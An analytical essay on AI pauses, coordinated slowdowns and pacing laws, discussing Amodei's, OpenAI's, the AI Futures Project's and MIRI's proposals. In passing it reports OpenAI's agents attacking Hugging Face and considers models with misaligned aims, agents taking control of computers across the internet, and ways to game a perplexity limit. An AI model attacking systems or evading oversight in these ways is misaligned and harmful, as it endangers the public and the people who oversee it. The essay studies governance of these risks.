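Anthropic has partly answered the objection. Its policy requires a delay if the company has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead, though much depends on what Anthropic means by "soon" and "significant". Amodei also writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping would be a much larger step than a pause, but this commitment is of little use in the example, because a manager could see a 46 percent chance that one model has bad aims and still believe that the company would eventually learn to build a safe one.

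The slowdowns of 2026 are the best evidence against the critics, because they show that leading developers will sometimes make real sacrifices. However, three of the five slowdowns followed an incident that everyone could see, and the November delay didn't depend on how anyone interpreted an ambiguous test. These cases therefore don't show what a company would do with the audit result in the example.

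### Do calls for a slowdown help the companies already in front?

Critics also charge that frontier companies talk about danger to protect their position. Complying with rules on testing and audits takes a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. And if every developer slows by the same proportion, the leader keeps its lead for longer.

Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, describes this as a familiar criticism of Amodei and rejects it. She thinks he feels a genuine obligation to explain what he expects to happen. In *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, she adds that he made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them as Anthropic caught up. That is good evidence that he didn't invent them to protect a lead. It is weaker evidence on whether the rules he wants would benefit Anthropic now, since a sincere person can still propose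 rules that suit his company.

The charge of self-interest is much weaker against a company that pauses alone, since its rivals get closer and it gets no protection from competition in return. A lone pause is one of the few ways a leader can show that its warnings aren't just self-interest. But the pause has to be long enough to harm the company's position, because a company could easily accept a six-week delay in exchange for laws that kept new competitors out for years.

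### Making a pause more credible

A company can make stopping more likely by deciding in advance whose agreement is needed to stop or to continue. Suppose five senior people each have an independent 60 percent chance of concluding from the audit that the company should stop. The chance that it stops then depends heavily on the voting rule.

| Rule | Chance of a pause if each person is 60% likely to favour it | If each is 20% likely |
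|---|---|---|
| The company stops only if all five agree to stop | 8% | Less than 1% |
| The majority decides | 68% | 6% |
| The company stops unless all five agree to continue | 99% | 67% |

The last rule would protect the company against hopeful readings of the evidence, but it would also cause many pauses that most of the five thought unnecessary. It makes the most sense for a short first pause, such as three weeks while a second team repeats the audit. The company could then require a majority for anything longer. Real executives talk to one another and share the same incentives, so the differences between the rules would be smaller than in the table.

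A trigger fixed in advance helps only if the company can't easily change it when a model gets close. Anthropic raised its threshold for automated research two weeks after saying it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the old one. When Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to define ASL-4 in time, Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. A company could address this by publishing any change a few months before it takes effect and keeping the old rule for models already in training. It should also write down beforehand which results would count as inconclusive and what it would do about them.

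Managers will find stopping less frightening if they have prepared for it and know what it will involve. A company near its trigger could move a tenth of its capability researchers to safety work and keep a list of who would follow if it stopped. It could then rehearse for a week by cancelling a small training run and seeing how long the reassigned staff and computers take to complete a useful audit. The rehearsal might reveal that they need four weeks to get started, which would make a pause with six weeks of lead left nearly worthless. Anthropic already has some practice from transferring staff in the summer and autumn of 2026.

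Other companies could also promise to stop when one of them finds a problem. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and tells the other developers, who pause related work. Each resumes only after it has analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If everyone complied, the company in the example could take its seven weeks and keep the six-week lead it had after the audit. But its rivals would have to believe that it had a real problem and wasn't trying to slow them down. They would probably want their own evaluator to see the results, and the companies would find it hard to agree on whether an unclear audit counted as a failure.

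Outside verification could settle some of these doubts, especially if evaluators inside the company had the right to publish without the managers' approval. The evaluators could also report directly to the board and the trust, so that the directors would hear about the 46 percent estimate as well as the 30 percent one.

Amodei wants the law to go further. Mathur reports that under Amodei's proposed framework, regulators could block internal training and use of a model, as well as its release, if they considered the risk unacceptable. A regulator would have to interpret the same unclear audit and might have less technical skill than the company. But it would own no shares in the company and have no lead to lose, and it could apply the same standard to the company's rival.

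## What follows when the lead is used up?

When a company has paused for all of a four-month lead, a rival has an equally capable model. If nothing else has changed, the same dangers arrive four months later than they would have, and two companies are equally close to them. The value of the pause depends on what the company achieved during it.

Clymer's imaginary company can end up handing over to AI, securing a long coordinated pause or sacrificing its own position. Karnofsky's imaginary company, Magma, can also go on building AI once it has systems it trusts. Magma weighs "action risk", the danger that its own AI causes a catastrophe, against "inaction risk", the danger that someone else's AI causes one because Magma held back.

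### Resuming with a sound safety case

The simplest outcome is that the company finishes its safety case and resumes training. The safety case has to cover the next model as well as the one staff have been studying, so it should include what the new training will change and which results would make the company stop. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI now writes safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He thought older safety policies had focused too much on releasing finished models.

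A sound case reduces action risk but not the risk from the rival's model. Suppose that without a pause, the leader's next model and the rival's each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is then 19 percent. If the pause cuts the leader's risk to 4 percent, the combined risk falls only to about 14 percent. If the rival's risk also falls to 4 percent, the combined risk falls to about 8 percent.

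### Making rivals safer

So the leader has good reason to give its safety methods away. Karnofsky wanted Magma to keep making its methods cheaper and easier to use, because a rival that has just caught up is unlikely to adopt one that adds weeks to every training run. He also suggested that his imagined international agency could make the best method known a minimum standard. Any system above a certain capability would have to do at least as well in alignment tests as it would have done if its developer had used that method.

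If the leader shares a safety method in the second month of its pause, the rival can use it on the model that catches up with the leader's. By the last day of the pause, the rival has already trained that model.

Magma could also use its trusted AI to protect people from other developers' systems, for example by searching for signs of AI acting against its users or by helping inspectors enforce an agreement. Karnofsky suggested that Magma might supply some of these products only to countries that accept inspection. All of this requires a trustworthy AI, which may be the hardest thing for Magma to achieve in four months.

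### Handing over to AI

Handing work over to AI is a good outcome only if the evidence would justify it even if the company had no rivals. A company that hands over because its lead has run out is accepting whatever evidence it has. The handover should also be reversible for as long as possible. If AI runs the safety research but people still decide when to train the next model, they can take the research back. In the AI 2040 roadmap, AI also makes the strategic decisions, so a mistake would be much harder to undo.

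By December 2026, critics were calling plans to let AI take charge "handoverism". Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes the dispute. Apollo Research warned of the risks and wanted companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they had automated. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denied supporting a handover. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wanted people to stay in control by keeping well-aligned AI ahead of any misaligned AI, and keeping misaligned AI too weak to endanger the world. But Barak thinks the industry isn't on course for this. His plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

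Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover he has seen is either worse or unstable, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all. If he is right, a company that pauses and then resumes can only affect how well it prepares for a handover. Barak's plan would avoid a handover, but it needs a slowdown that no company can bring about alone.

### Being overtaken

The company may also reach the end of its lead with an unsafe model and remain paused while its rival moves ahead. This is least harmful if the rival is careful and accepts help, as in OpenAI's Charter, and most harmful if the rival ignores everything the company has learned.

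Some benefits of the pause would last. Defenders would have repaired their software, and officials would have seen evidence of the danger. But the company couldn't gain time this way again unless it regained the lead, and within a few months its model might be too weak to show the problems that appear in the rival's. Clymer's version, in which the company deliberately gives up its position, is worthwhile only if it changes what other developers or governments do.

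### The pause as a bridge

Many supporters of a slowdown therefore see one company's pause mainly as a way to gain time for a larger agreement. But agreements take longer to reach than leads last. On 10 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei was calling for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. On 30 November, he was still offering what he called "an early outline" of legislation. If a company with a four-month lead had paused in June to wait for that law, its lead would have run out in October.

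Voluntary agreements can be quicker. In September, the White House persuaded leading developers to sign an accord that Amodei says recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But a company can admit inspectors much more easily than it can promise to stop. A pause could plausibly give negotiators time to finish a nearly settled agreement, but it is too short to negotiate one from scratch.

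*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes an agreement that developers could prepare in advance. Besides stopping work on similar models when one fails a danger test, they would restrict access to those they had already released and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett set out four versions:

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
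| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore it |
| Collective agreement | It has promised the others | Competition law may forbid the agreement |
| Shared auditor | Its contract with the auditor requires it | Developers can refuse to hire the auditor |
| Law | The government requires it | Legislation is slow, and rivals abroad are exempt |

Competition law is an obstacle because it generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor might avoid some of the problem, since the developers wouldn't have to deal with each other directly. Altman said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting to make their own work safer. That is true of a safety case, which a company can write by itself, but a joint limit on training would require an agreement between rivals.

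Agreeing on the details may be harder than agreeing on the principle. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but there is still much room for disagreement about what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous. After Altman described three pacing proposals to his staff, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree.

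### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

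Amodei's first step is for each frontier company to admit outside evaluators, who would check its training methods as well as its finished models, much as supervisors already work inside some banks. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it. Amodei doesn't insist on this order. The evaluators come first mainly because the other two steps require someone who can confirm that a company has slowed.

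He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from the models of the time. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra "year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

### The five principles for a law

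In November, Amodei proposed turning much of this into American law. UA.News summarises his five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and they report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and a regulator can block those that are too dangerous.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
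4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The regulator can extend the wait, and there are narrow exceptions for safety work.
5. The law restrains the pace at the frontier, either by limiting the computing power companies spend on raising capability or by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Amodei prefers thresholds to a limit on computing power and would let a regulator set them. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. According to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him on both points, Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the new law.

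The waiting period is the most specific proposal. Suppose, as a simple example, that each new model takes four months of research at today's speed, and that each makes research 1.5 times as fast as it was with the previous one. The table shows when each model would be finished under a 75-day waiting period, the middle of Amodei's range.

| Model | Finished in month, without a wait | Finished in month, with a wait | Delay in months |
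|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Second | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Third | 8.4 | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| Fourth | 9.6 | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| Fifth | 10.4 | 13.3 | 2.9 |

The fifth model arrives about three months late, similar to the delay in the AI Futures Project's more detailed estimates. But even with the wait, the time between models shrinks from 3.5 months to 1.4, because staff are using AI that is only one or two generations old. A regulator that wanted to stop the acceleration would have to keep lengthening the wait, so the power to extend it may matter more than the number of days in the law.

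### OpenAI's answer

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that people could monitor what its models were doing.

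OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other tests. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that in OpenAI's own figures perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from training after pretraining. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

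Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it would look weaker than it was. They still think the limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a rule that only requires a convincing safety case.

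Amodei's plan relies on a regulator that can block a model, whereas Altman and Brockman don't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, UA.News notes. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. Until others adopt comparable standards, though, a cautious company has to guess what its rivals are doing. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports.

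### Why the AI Futures Project wants an international deal

The AI Futures Project supports Amodei's risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would lengthen the waiting period. But Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how far the United States can get on its own.

The arithmetic supports Lifland. Suppose all American developers stop completely while Chinese ones, seven months behind, keep their present pace. China catches up in seven months. If the American companies slow to half speed instead, China catches up in 14 months, but the Americans make seven months' progress in the meantime. Either way, dangerous capabilities arrive seven months late. A domestic law can therefore delay them only by about the length of the American lead over China, unless the United States accepts falling behind.

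Amodei hopes for a slowdown of a year or two, and says the United States could keep its lead if the pacing were coordinated. Both are possible only if China slows too. It might slow somewhat without an agreement, since Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wants Congress to pass three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. A year or two looks unrealistic with the present average lead of seven months, but would look realistic if chip controls stretched the lead to 18 months.

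Lifland would go much further. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. His plan also begins with a pause to give negotiators time, but the whole country would pause, and they would get about seven months instead of three or four.

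He also thinks a limit on the computing power companies use for AI research would be better than Amodei's thresholds. Because no one can measure the risk well, he expects disputes over which models regulators should block, whereas inspectors can count chips. But better algorithms get more from the same chips. Anthropic puts this gain at threefold a year, and at that rate a fixed limit would still permit rapid progress, though researchers with fewer chips for experiments would probably find better algorithms more slowly.

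### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, doubts that any plan to continue at a slower pace is safe enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its technical governance team argues that developers barely understand how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them. The team wants countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, inspections and controls on specialised chips needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Countries would then use it to halt that work until researchers have good reason to believe they can continue without a catastrophe, which could take decades.

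The team compares a halt with three alternatives, using its own judgements of the risk:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project to build advanced AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

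These ratings assume that each scenario happens as described. A halt gets the best ratings, but the team accepts that it would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy. A failed attempt at a halt could be worse than its ratings if the countries that complied fell behind one that cheated.

The case for building an Off Switch is stronger than the case for using it immediately. People who disagree about alignment might still want the ability to stop AI development, because the inspections involved would also help against terrorism and other threats. An Off Switch would also make a company's pause more useful as a way to give governments time to act, since those that saw alarming evidence would already have a way to respond.

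### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping AI development. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

The worry about authoritarian states is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a halt that inspectors could also verify in China. MIRI and Amodei therefore disagree partly about whether such inspections could work. The September essay describes the inspections as a serious challenge and says an agreement with authoritarian governments is worth attempting.

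Any delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Some people who might otherwise have lived would die during a one-year delay, and far more would die during a delay of decades. But a catastrophe would take those benefits away permanently, so whether a longer delay is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce that risk.

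That makes Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely the most important of the three. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts it. The evidence from automated alignment research supports Amodei on faults that researchers can measure, but does little to show that anyone knows how to align superintelligence. His position is easier to defend for the next year or two of development than for what might follow.

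### What each approach buys

| Approach | Delay it might provide | Who has to agree | What could end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company spends its lead | About three months at the median lead, and up to nine in Greenblatt's Plan C | The company's managers and board | A rival draws level |
| American developers slow together, by agreement or law | About seven months, or one to two years with a longer lead over China | The main developers, or Congress and the president | China catches up, or a new government drops the rules |
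| The United States and China slow together | About ten years in *AI 2040*, and perhaps decades under MIRI's halt | Both governments, and eventually any other country with enough chips | Secret projects, or methods that need too few chips for inspectors to notice |

The political will a pause needs rises at least as fast as the time it gains. A few people can start a pause at one company, but a law needs support from politicians, most of whom haven't seen the evidence. UA.News reports that Donald Trump was sceptical when Amodei first called for a slower pace. An international deal also has to survive suspicion between the United States and China. The two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but warning each other about accidents is a much smaller step than letting each other's inspectors count their chips.

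A longer slowdown also needs a rule for when to resume. A company's pause ends when a rival catches up, whether or not the safety work is finished, but under a law or a treaty, somebody has to decide when that work is finished. Amodei would let a regulator set the thresholds. OpenAI would first consider whether people can monitor a model, and MIRI would wait for "justified confidence" that progress can continue safely. None of them has yet proposed a test that both a careful developer and its least careful rival would be likely to accept.
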